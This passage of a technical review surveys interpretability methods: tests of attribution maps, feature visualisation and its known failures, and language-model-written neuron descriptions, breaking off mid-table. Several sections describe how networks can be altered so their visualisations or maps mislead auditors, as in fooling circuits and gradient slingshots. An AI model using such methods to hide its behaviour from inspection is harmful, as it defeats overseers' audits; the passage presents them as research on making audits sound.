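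Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each setting, on three sets of photographs. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random scores, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad did not help either. Two similar methods beat random scores by a wide margin: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. The researchers could not explain why, but noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

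Song, Cha and Seo (2023) suggest an explanation in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*: ROAR gives better scores to maps that remove pixels in large blocks, even if the blocks are random. They removed half of each bird photograph without using a network to choose the pixels. When they removed random pixels, the retrained networks were right 70.99% of the time, but when they removed a single random rectangle, accuracy was only 28.15%. The neighbours of a missing pixel usually reveal its colour, whereas a rectangle can hide the bird's whole head.

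Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of several methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a variant designed to reduce some of ROAR's other biases, in 78 of 81. Across methods, the smoothness of the maps before blurring accounted for 82–95% of the variation in retrained accuracy.

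An earlier experiment also suggests that smoothing attribution maps can improve their ROAR scores. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method, and that smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. Smoothing may also explain part of the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, so their ROAR scores are not enough reason to prefer them.

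ROAR has other limits because the retrained network is not the one the map was meant to explain. Suppose the original network recognised terriers by the left ear. A correct map would highlight that ear and ROAR would remove it, but the retrained network could learn to use the right ear instead, and its accuracy might not fall. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) also points out that the positions of missing pixels are themselves a cue, so the retrained network may recognise a terrier from the shape of the removed area.

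A smooth map beats a random-pixel control too easily. A better control removes the same number of pixels using a similarly smooth map from a different photograph. This also detects maps that do well only because they highlight the centre of the picture, where the object usually is.

### Changes that should make no difference

An image file can record brightness from 0 for black to 1 for white, or from −1 for black to 0 for white. A network can work equally well with either scale if its biases change to match. For example, a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(2x)$ outputs 1 for a pixel with $x = 0.5$. On the other scale, the same pixel has $x = -0.5$, and $\text{ReLU}(2x + 2)$ also gives 1. The slope is 2 in both cases, but gradient × input is 1 on the first scale and −1 on the second.

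Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, ran this test on a network that recognised handwritten digits. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps on the two scales. The maps from gradient × input, LRP, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero differed between the scales. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gave the same map on both, because the baseline changes with the scale (black is 0 on one and −1 on the other).

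They then added a checkered pattern to every image and adjusted the biases to cancel it out. The network's outputs stayed the same, but the pattern appeared in the integrated gradients maps even with a uniformly black baseline. The adjusted network processed the checkered pattern alone as the original network had processed a black image, so adding the pattern to the baseline would have restored the original map. Users of integrated gradients can avoid this problem by processing the baseline in the same way as the image.

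Maps can also differ between two photographs that look identical. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered images so slightly that people could not see the difference. The network gave both versions the same label, but the maps were very different. This happened with gradient maps and integrated gradients, among other methods.

A function with one input shows how this can happen to the gradient:

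$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x)$$

The function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01. Its slope is $1 + \cos(100x)$, which is 2 at $x = 0$ and about 0 at $x = 0.031$, so a tiny change in the input can eliminate the gradient while the output hardly moves. Both slopes are correct. Similarly, the gradient at one photograph can be correct without describing how the network handles all photographs like it. Someone who wants to hide a network's reliance on a watermark may therefore be able to supply photographs whose maps highlight something else.

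Researchers can check for this with only a few copies of the photograph, each with a little noise added. If the top-scoring regions differ between copies, the map cannot support a claim about which region matters in general.

### Inputs that help without being evidence

Suppose a classifier receives two numbers. One is the brightness of the animal, $x_1 = s + n$, where $s$ is positive for dogs and negative for cats, and $n$ is the lighting in the room. The other is the brightness of a blank wall, $x_2 = n$. The best linear model is

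$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

which subtracts the lighting and gets every animal right. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the gradient gives the wall as much importance as the animal. For a dog with $s = 1$ and $n = 3$, the inputs are 4 and 3. Gradient × input gives them scores of 4 and −3, as do integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zero.

The wall looks the same on average whether the animal is a dog or a cat, but a user who saw its score of −3 might conclude that it was strong evidence against "dog". Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it is unrelated to the answer but improves a prediction by removing noise from another input. If $s$ and $n$ are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, a model given only the wall is right 50% of the time, a model given only the animal's brightness is right 75% of the time, and a model given both is always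 right.

The map correctly shows that the network uses the wall, so the tests above do not flag the wall's score as a mistake. The scores add up to the output of 1, and removing the wall and retraining lowers the accuracy from 100% to 75%. Taking the difference between two logits removed the problem when sunlight raised both equally, but it does not remove it here. To find out whether the wall is also evidence about the animal, one has to train a small classifier on that region alone and see if it beats chance.

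Suppressors also complicate a small experiment by Hooker and colleagues. They generated data with 16 inputs, all containing some of the same random noise, but only 4 carrying any signal about the label. They removed inputs according to the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 without signal first. The model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but when they retrained the model, its accuracy did not fall until they began removing the inputs that carried signal.

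The original model did depend on the 12 other inputs, because the best linear model for these data uses them to cancel the shared noise. The quick fall therefore reflects a real dependence, although Hooker and colleagues took it as an error that retraining corrects. A retrained model doesn't need the 12 inputs, since the 4 informative ones differ enough to cancel the noise among themselves. Deletion without retraining measures which inputs a particular model relies on, though unfamiliar inputs can distort the result, while ROAR measures which inputs any such model would need.

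The same distinction matters for benchmarks that use artificial data with a known answer. If the answer key lists only the inputs that carry signal about the label, the benchmark will penalise a method for correctly reporting a suppressor, so the key has to describe the network instead. XAI-Units, a 2025 benchmark by Lee and colleagues, uses networks whose behaviour the researchers know, so they can work out the correct scores.

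### What complete scores cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the scores from integrated gradients and Shapley values can be no better than random guessing for answering questions about how a model behaves. The result covers every method that satisfies completeness and is linear, meaning that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. It assumes that the set of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

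An attribution score can satisfy completeness without showing which way the output will move when the input changes. Suppose a model has one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Completeness then forces the score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. This is 1 for the model $f(x) = x$, and also 1 for a model that rises from 0 to 2 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls in a straight line through 1 at $x = 1$. But a small increase in the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Running each model again at $x = 1.01$ shows this difference, with outputs of 1.01 and 0.98.

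A model with several inputs can be a sum of such one-input functions. Integrated gradients and Shapley values score each function separately, so the same ambiguity can arise for every input.

The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but it doesn't show that they fail on most trained networks. If a network is nearly linear between the baseline and the photograph, the score indicates which way the output will move. But the map alone does not show whether the network is nearly linear there. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on inputs that answer that question. For example, one can test whether the terrier's red collar affects the label by changing the collar's colour and running the network again.

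Attribution rankings face a different limit when several networks are equally accurate. Suppose a terrier's ears almost always appear together. One training run might produce a network that relies on the left ear, and another run a network that relies on the right. A faithful ranking must put first whichever ear the network relies on. A stable ranking must be the same for both networks, and a complete ranking must order every pair of inputs, so it cannot leave the ears tied. No ranking can meet all three requirements. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves this for any kind of model, given only that the inputs rank differently in importance across equally good models. The proof was checked with Lean, a proof-checking program, but only retraining can show whether the condition holds for a given network.

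A network's ranking is the right one for explaining that particular network, even if another training run would change it. But the map of one network is not enough to show which parts of a dog matter for recognising dogs. Averaging over several networks and reporting the ears as tied would be more accurate.

### Searching for a cue that nobody suspects

People often use attribution maps to find shortcuts, such as a classifier recognising a disease from a hospital's tag on the X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works when the user does not already know the shortcut. They added artificial cues to images, trained models that verifiably relied on them, and measured how reliably explanations revealed the cues. They tested attribution methods, methods that score human concepts,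 and methods that rank training images by their influence.

The methods were ineffective when the cue was unknown, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heat map can show where a cue is, but not that the area's blur is what matters. A user who sees the background highlighted might suspect the colour of the grass, the fence or the shadows. If the user already suspects blur, sharpening the background and running the network again is a more direct test than any map.

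Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also found that attribution maps sometimes made a model appear to rely on a spurious cue when it did not. A map that highlights a hospital tag is therefore a reason to remove the tag and measure the change in the output, but not enough reason to reject the model.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may help detect unknown cues. It compares explanations of models that rely on a cue with explanations of models that do not. A difference between the two sets shows that the explanations contain some trace of the cue. But someone investigating a suspicious network usually has no clean version to compare it with, and might not notice the trace in a single map. The result is therefore stronger evidence that explanations can contain information about a cue than that people will find it.

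### Which test to use

The quickest checks on a single map are running the randomisation test, recomputing the map on a few noisy copies of the input, and computing a second map for a rival label. They take seconds and can rule out a bad map before anyone spends days on retraining. The other tests are worth running when the map shows the symptom they test for or when the conclusion depends on it.

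| Symptom | Test | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The map looks like an outline of the photograph | Randomise all the weights and compare the maps, keeping the signs | The map hardly changes |
| The map seems to highlight every object | Compute it for "dog" and again for "cat" | The two maps are nearly the same |
| The map is speckled but passes the randomisation test | Blur its top-scoring patches, then blur random patches of equal size | The output falls no further for the top-scoring patches |
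| Deleting the bright pixels ruins the prediction | Retrain on the altered images, or use a less disruptive replacement | Deleting random pixels does as much damage |
| A smooth map wins on ROAR | Blur the rival maps, and try maps from other photographs | The advantage disappears |
| The map depends on the brightness scale | Convert the image, the biases and the baseline together | The map still changes |
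| Similar photographs give different maps | Add slight noise to one photograph several times | The top-scoring regions change |
| A region that seems irrelevant gets a large score | Train a small classifier on that region alone | It does no better than chance, so the region is not evidence by itself |
| The ranking changes after retraining | Train several networks from different random weights | The ranking holds only for some of them |
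| The map points to a suspicious tag | Remove the tag and run the network again | The output hardly changes |

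## Showing what a neuron responds to: feature visualisation and example inputs

An attribution map explains the network's output for one photograph. To find out what a neuron responds to in general, researchers can search a dataset for the inputs that activate it most, or build such an input from scratch. The second method is called feature visualisation, or activation maximisation.

### Building an image step by step

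The procedure starts with an image of random noise. A backward pass gives the slope of the neuron's activation $a$ with respect to every pixel, and each pixel then moves slightly in the direction that raises the activation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the step as

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The weights stay fixed and only the image changes. After many repetitions the image reaches a local maximum, which no small change can improve, though a very different image might activate the neuron even more.

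Most versions also subtract a penalty $R(x)$ that is large for images unlike photographs:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,\left[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\right]$$

For a linear neuron, $a(x) = w \cdot x$, with $\lambda$ times the squared length of $x$ as the penalty, the optimal input is $x^* = w/(2\lambda)$, which is a scaled picture of the neuron's weights. Deeper neurons have no such formula, so we have to search for the image.

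The activation being maximised can belong to one neuron, to a whole channel (the same neuron applied at every position), or to an output. For outputs, *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports better pictures from maximising the logit than the probability. The easiest way to raise the probability of "dog" is often to lower the logits of the other labels, and the resulting picture may not show a dog.

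### Why plain optimisation gives noise

Without a penalty or some other constraint, the result is usually a speckled image that activates the neuron strongly and looks like nothing. An invented neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose its activation is

$$a = 10s + \sum_{k=1}^{1000} 0.5\,e_k$$

where $s$ is the amount of snout in the image and each $e_k$ is the amount of some fine pattern, such as stripes one pixel wide. Photographs contain almost none of the fine patterns, so on photographs this neuron is a good snout detector. But each gradient step adds 10 units of snout and 0.5 units of all 1,000 fine patterns. Measured by squared size, that is 100 for the snout and 250 for the patterns, so 71% of the picture is noise.

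Olah and colleagues say that nobody fully understands why real networks respond to fine patterns. They think these responses are closely related to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that alter a network's answer. Part of the cause seems to be that many layers move their filters two or more pixels at a time. Some pixels then fall under more filter positions than others, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

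### Four repairs

A direct way to reduce noise is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the image slightly after each step. Both methods also suppress edges, which the neuron may respond to.

Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, often with a slight rotation and change of scale. If the image contains stripes one pixel wide, a shift of one pixel puts the light stripes where the dark ones were. A step that would have strengthened the stripes now weakens them, so over many steps the changes cancel out. A larger feature, such as a snout, barely changes when it shifts by one pixel, so the steps continue to strengthen it.

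Another repair is to have the search adjust the strengths of waves that add up to the image (the Fourier basis) instead of adjusting pixels. The waves are rescaled so that fine ones, which are less common in photographs, are also harder to produce. In the invented example, we could write $e_k = 0.1\,q_k$ and optimise $q_k$. The slope with respect to $q_k$ is 0.05, and each change in $q_k$ alters the pattern by only a tenth as much, so a step adds 0.005 units of the pattern instead of 0.5. The snout grows as before, and the noise falls from 71% of the picture to less than 0.1%. Fine patterns can still grow, but more slowly, and Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the rescaling only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images.

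The strongest constraint is a learned image prior. It restricts the search to the outputs of a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic pictures. The results are the most lifelike, but part of their content may come from the generator. For example, if a neuron responds only to fur and the generator only produces fur on dogs, the image will include a dog.

For most of their pictures, Olah and colleagues used rescaled waves, jitter of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of scale of up to 5%. They ran 2,560 steps per image, each with a forward and a backward pass, which is over a hundred times the computation a simple gradient map needs.

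These repairs still produce one kind of image per neuron. To get several, Olah and colleagues optimise a batch together and add a diversity term that penalises similarity between its members. They measure the style of each image by how strongly channels $i$ and $j$ are active at the same positions:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{u,v} A^i_{uv}A^j_{uv}, \qquad C = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b \neq a}\frac{G^a \cdot G^b}{\|G^a\|\,\|G^b\|}$$

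Here $A^i_{uv}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $(u, v)$, and $G^a$ is the table of $G_{ij}$ values for image $a$, written as one long vector. A single visualisation of one neuron showed two eyes and the curved top of a dog's head. The diverse set included images without eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds mainly to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. For another neuron, the diverse set showed cats, foxes and cars, an interpretation that researchers revisited in 2026. Because the diversity term rewards differences between images, it can introduce details, such as stray eyes, that have nothing to do with the neuron.

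*VITAL* (2025) reports cleaner images than earlier methods produce, especially for newer architectures such as image transformers, on which most methods work poorly. It concedes that no method yet handles complex spatial arrangements well. A picture's clarity may come more from the constraint than from the network. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that methods with a learned prior inevitably score well on realism, because the prior keeps their images close to natural ones. It proposes three scores for comparing methods and says that none is sufficient on its own.

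### Collecting real examples

The simpler method is to run the network on a dataset, record the neuron's activation for each input, and look at the inputs with the highest values. This needs no optimisation, only one forward pass per input. A single run over the dataset can collect activations for every neuron in the network.

The main weakness of example inputs is that features occur together in real photographs, so a neuron that responds to dogs' eyes and one that responds to whole faces may have the same top examples. Olah and colleagues argue that optimising an image can distinguish the two neurons, because it adds only what raises the activation.

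The examples that activate a neuron most strongly can also be unrepresentative of what it responds to. Suppose a network is given 10,000 photographs, and one neuron's activation exceeds 9 on 20 photographs of Dalmatians and lies between 4 and 9 on another 600 of leopards, ladybirds and polka-dot dresses. The top nine examples would all be Dalmatians, but 97% of the photographs that clearly activate the neuron contain no Dalmatians. "Spots" is the better description because it also covers the weaker activations, which later layers receive too.

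It is better to divide the range of activations into bands, draw perhaps ten inputs at random from each, and record how many inputs each band holds. The band near zero is worth including because it may contain Dalmatians that don't activate the neuron.

Network Dissection labels units by matching them to a list of concepts, instead of having a person look at examples. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored how well each unit's activations align with labelled concepts in a broad image collection, and named units after objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials or colours. They also scored random combinations of units for comparison. The longer *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) concludes that single units are significantly more interpretable than arbitrary axes of the same space. The method is easy to repeat across networks,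 but it can only give a unit a name that is already on the list.

### Text, and top examples that change with the dataset

Optimisation is harder for language models because words can't be changed in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can. Optimisation can adjust the vector for "dog" gradually, but the result will match no token, and the nearest real token may hardly activate the neuron. Trying every text is impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten. A workable compromise is to use the gradient to shortlist replacements for one token, then test each with a forward pass. Jitter has no good equivalent for text either, because swapping a word may change the content, whereas shifting a photograph by a pixel does not. Top examples are therefore more practical for text.

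The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can be seriously misleading about what it responds to. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) collected the top sentences for neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early transformer language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia question-answering passages described events and began with a date, and those from novels showed characters taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. A researcher who used only one of these datasets could have described the neuron confidently and missed the other two patterns.

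Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were a neuron's top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. The same test on 33 random directions in activation space led both annotators to find patterns for 82% of them. A pattern among a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is special, because random directions show patterns about as often.

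They attribute the illusion to the geometry of the space. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region, distinct enough for a linear classifier to tell the datasets apart with high accuracy. For any direction, the sentences furthest along it are a cluster at the edge of the dataset's region, so they resemble each other. Another dataset has a different edge, so the sentences there share a different theme.

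Some patterns hold across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the frequency of particular words rises or falls steadily along a neuron's direction. It did for 27% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23% in the question-answering passages, but for only 7% in both. A description of a neuron should therefore hold on at least one dataset unlike the one used to produce it, and the same search along random directions should find fewer such patterns.

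### Can people predict what a neuron will do?

If a visualisation explains a neuron, someone who has seen it should be able to predict the neuron's response to a new image. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Inception V1, the network that Olah and colleagues had used. Ten participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

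Synthetic images raised accuracy to 82%, so they are informative. Photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, raised it to 92%, and participants also gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster with them. In a follow-up with 23 people, experts did no better than laypeople. With only one reference image, accuracy was about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Channels picked for their readable visualisations gave no significant advantage, so a poor choice of channels does not explain the result.

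Photographs may help because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answer this objection by saying that the purpose is to explain how a network handles natural inputs, which seems right for most uses. The task was as easy as possible because the two test photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range.

Proponents of synthetic images claim that they separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it, such as an eye from the face around it, so a fairer test would measure how well they help people identify causes. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used photographs that strongly activated a channel. The researchers made two versions of each photograph, covering a square patch that lowered the activation as much as possible in one and as little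 as possible in the other. Participants had to say which version activated the channel more. They were divided into five groups of 50, each given a different kind of reference image or none.

People were right 60% of the time without reference images and about 67% of the time with synthetic ones. Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the important patch all gave 66% or 67%. Always choosing the photograph whose main object was still visible, which requires no knowledge of the channel, gave 63%. The two lead researchers did only 1 to 6 points better than the paid participants, so the participants' carelessness doesn't explain the small gain. The experiment covers one network and one size of square patch, which may be too coarse to separate an eye from the face around it. Even so, synthetic images did not show their claimed advantage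 over photographs on a task where it should have been largest.

### Larger and newer networks

Larger networks might be easier to interpret, because they have more neurons to divide among their features. To test this, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the prediction task on nine image networks, with over 1,900 participants and 84 randomly chosen units per network. The networks had between 6.8 million (Inception V1) and 89 million weights, and their training sets had between 1 million and 400 million images.

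None of the networks was easier to interpret than Inception V1, which was almost a decade old by then. Participants were right about 80% of the time with photographs, and for every network they did worse with synthetic images. Synthetic images helped more for a network trained to resist adversarial examples than for its ordinary counterpart, which fits the account of noise above, but photographs still helped more.

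Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by drawing the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation and the corresponding low end, instead of using the most extreme photographs in the dataset. Accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The distribution of activations tapered off smoothly, with no sign that the units do something different at the very top. People had learned to recognise little beyond the extremes, which is the strongest practical reason to sample the whole range of activations.

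### Networks with unrelated visualisations

The visualisations in these experiments were at least somewhat informative, but visualisations are not always so. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with how the networks process photographs.

Their fooling circuit replaces a unit $F$, which responds to feathers, with a unit $A$ that responds to feathers in photographs but has the visualisation of a doughnut. It uses an existing doughnut unit $D$ and a small added classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant $k$, the wiring amounts to

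$$B = \text{ReLU}(D - kE), \quad C = \text{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E)), \quad A = \text{ReLU}(B + C)$$

Let $k = 1000$, and suppose the doughnut unit outputs $D = 8$ and the feather unit outputs $F = 5$. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so $B = 0$ and $C = 5$, and $A$ equals the feather unit's output, 5. For a synthetic image, $E = 0$, so $B = 8$ and $C = 0$, and $A$ equals the doughnut unit's output, 8. The search starts from noise and never produces anything resembling a photograph, so it follows the doughnut unit's gradient throughout.

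The classifier was right on 99.49% of unseen images. When Geirhos and colleagues gave every output unit of Inception V1 a false visualisation, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the units' visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

A second construction, which needs no classifier, relies on synthetic images usually activating a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added filters with a bias negative enough to keep them at zero on photographs. The filters switch on only when the activation rises beyond the natural range, and they then largely determine the image the search produces. In another network, ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units in one layer nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

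Anyone who inspected the architecture could find these added parts. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) adjusted only the existing weights, changing the network's behaviour mainly on the unnatural images that the search passes through. In one ResNet-50, the visualisation of the "wolf spider" output then showed the eyes and fur of a Dalmatian, while accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%.

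Real examples exposed the change. About 72 of the 100 photographs that most activated the spider output were the same before and after, and the top ones still showed mostly spiders. An auditor without the original network could still see that the photographs and the synthetic image disagree. Geirhos and colleagues warn that other researchers have manipulated top examples too, so agreement between the two does not rule out manipulation. Neither method is enough to judge a network from a supplier with a motive to hide something.

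### Do synthetic images take the same path in ordinary networks?

Nobody tampers with most networks, so Geirhos and colleagues also devised a check for normal ones. If a synthetic "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate the units for paws and whiskers in earlier layers, much as photographs of cats do. They compared the activations that pairs of images produced in each layer of Inception V1, using rank correlation $\rho$, and put the result on a common scale:

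$$\text{score} = \frac{\rho_{\text{synthetic, same class}} - \rho_{\text{photos, different classes}}}{\rho_{\text{photos, same class}} - \rho_{\text{photos, different classes}}}$$

A score of 1 means the synthetic cat is as similar to photographs of cats as those photographs are to each other. A score of 0 means it is no more similar to them than a photograph of an aeroplane is.

The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Differences in the earliest layers prove little, because a synthetic image can have odd colours and textures and still show the right object. But the middle layers respond to parts of objects, and there the activations for synthetic cats resembled those for real cats no more than the activations for pizzas did. The synthetic images activate the "cat" output largely by a different route, so they are poor evidence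 of how the network recognises a real cat. The experiment covered only the output units of one network and one visualisation method. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the check for any new method but caution that passing it would not prove the method reliable.

### What the extremes leave open

Better optimisation cannot remove every limit of feature visualisation. Geirhos and colleagues considered a perfect visualisation, which gives the inputs that produce a neuron's lowest and highest activation, along with both values. They asked how well someone could use this information to predict the neuron's activation for any other input.

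A unit with two inputs between 0 and 1 shows the difficulty. Compare

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2 \quad\text{and}\quad g(x_1, x_2) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$$

Both functions have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so their visualisations are identical. But at (1, 0), the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. Although these are about the simplest functions a unit could compute, the visualisation does not show whether the activation at (1, 0) is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

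Guessing that an activation is midway between the minimum and the maximum is wrong by at most half the range. The theorem shows that no way of interpreting the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, or even for functions that only rise with their inputs. Guarantees exist for constant functions and for straight lines with a single input. If the function is known to change slowly enough, the visualisation can also show which end of the range an activation is nearer to.

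Like the impossibility result for attribution scores, this result describes the worst case, and real units may be more predictable. It also covers only the two extremes. Measuring the activation at (1, 0) would distinguish $f$ from $g$. Sampling across a neuron's whole range extends this check to more inputs, but it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the sample.

### A source of hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualisation can accept most of these results. Olah and colleagues wrote from the start that it would never give a complete understanding on its own. In their example, the pictures only suggested "fur", and they then checked this against photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the method for exploring a network but advise against using it to confirm a claim.

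That defence is sound, but synthetic images are still not the best source of hypotheses. Photographs led to better predictions in 2020 and equally good ones in 2021, when adding synthetic images brought no further benefit. Photographs are also much easier to collect. Where a suitable dataset exists, researchers should start with real examples from across the neuron's activation range.

Synthetic images are still useful because they can suggest inputs that the dataset does not contain, which is why researchers have tried using feature synthesis to find trojans. They can also help check whether a direction represents the concept it has been labelled with. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses them alongside example photographs to check directions for concepts such as "boat" and "horse". The synthetic images showed exaggerated features of the intended concepts and were consistent with the photographs.

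A third use is to separate things that always occur together. Suppose a neuron's top examples all show dogs' faces, but its synthetic images show only fur. The next step is to measure its activation on test images that differ in just this respect, such as a fur rug and a shaved dog. If the neuron activates on the rug but not on the shaved dog, the result supports "fur" over "dog's face" as the explanation, and the claim no longer depends on anyone's interpretation of the synthetic images.

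## Describing neurons in words and scoring the descriptions

Reading example inputs by hand takes too long for a whole network. GPT-2 XL, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons in its MLP layers, and a person who spent five minutes on each would need about 12 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore have other language models write the descriptions. Since these models can produce a plausible description of almost anything, each description needs a score for how well it predicts the neuron's activations on new text.

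### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL in three steps:

1. Explain: GPT-4 reads excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation of each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short description.
2. Simulate: GPT-4 then gets the description and new excerpts, without the real activations, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token.
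3. Score: the score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Suppose a neuron responds to breeds of dog, but the description says only "terriers".

| Token | The | small | terrier | chased | spaniels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation $a_t$ | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted activation $p_t$ | 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(p_t - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2\,\sum_t (p_t - \bar p)^2}} = \frac{28}{\sqrt{60.8 \times 34}} \approx 0.62$$

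where the means are $\bar a = 2.8$ and $\bar p = 2$. Most of the loss comes from "spaniels". If a better description led GPT-4 to predict 6 there, the score would rise to 0.97. Removing the small false predictions for "small" and "chased" instead would raise it only to 0.75. Doubling every prediction would change nothing, because correlation ignores scale, so a high score does not mean that the predicted values are right.

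A description can score low because the neuron has no short description, because GPT-4 wrote a poor one, or because GPT-4 applied a good one badly. Bills and colleagues found that about 1.7% of the neurons had descriptions scoring above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining roughly half of the variation in activation. They tested these descriptions on a mix of random excerpts and excerpts that were among those that activated the neuron most strongly. On random excerpts alone, about 0.2% of the neurons had descriptions scoring above 0.7.

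### Asking only whether the neuron fires

Simulation requires a prediction for every token. Detection takes less compute because a judge model is given the description and a whole passage, and predicts only whether the neuron fires anywhere in it. If the judge misses passages where the neuron fires, this suggests that the description is too narrow. Predicting activations that don't occur suggests that it is too broad.

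Suppose the dog-breed neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 passages. Given the description "breeds of dog", the judge picks out 95 of the 100 and 20 others. Given "animals", it picks out all 100 and 900 others. A test that uses only passages where the neuron fires measures recall, the share of the neuron's firings that the description catches. "Animals" scores 100% and "breeds of dog" 95%, so the worse description scores higher. "Text" would also score 100%. The wrongly picked passages don't affect recall, but they lower precision, the share of picked passages on which the neuron fires, to 83% for "breeds of dog" and 10% for "animals".

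Adding random passages helps only a little, because random text seldom mentions animals and so rarely shows that the description "animals" is too broad. If half of the test passages activate the neuron and half are random ones that do not, "animals" is right on all of the first half and 91% of the second, for an overall accuracy of 95%. "Breeds of dog" gets 97%. Near misses, such as passages about cats, wolves and horses, show much faster that "animals" is too broad.

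### Descriptions and metrics that fail basic checks

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL as literal claims. One test checked whether a neuron fires on all and only the texts that mention the described concept. The other checked whether the neuron has the role its description implies, by changing its activation and seeing whether the model's use of the concept changed too. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect. A neuron can have a good description and still do little by itself, so the lack of causal effect counts more against using these descriptions as claims about a neuron's role than as claims about what it responds to.

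Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the metrics themselves in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They took the labels that record which inputs contain the described concept, removed many of the correct ones or added many false ones, and recomputed the scores. A useful metric's score should fall in both cases, but the scores from many common metrics hardly changed.

To see why, suppose a description of the dog-breed neuron picks out exactly the 100 passages on which the neuron fires. We then drop 50 of those passages at random or, in a separate check, add 100 random passages on which the neuron does not fire.

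| Metric | Perfect description | Half the labels removed | 100 false labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 50% | 100% |
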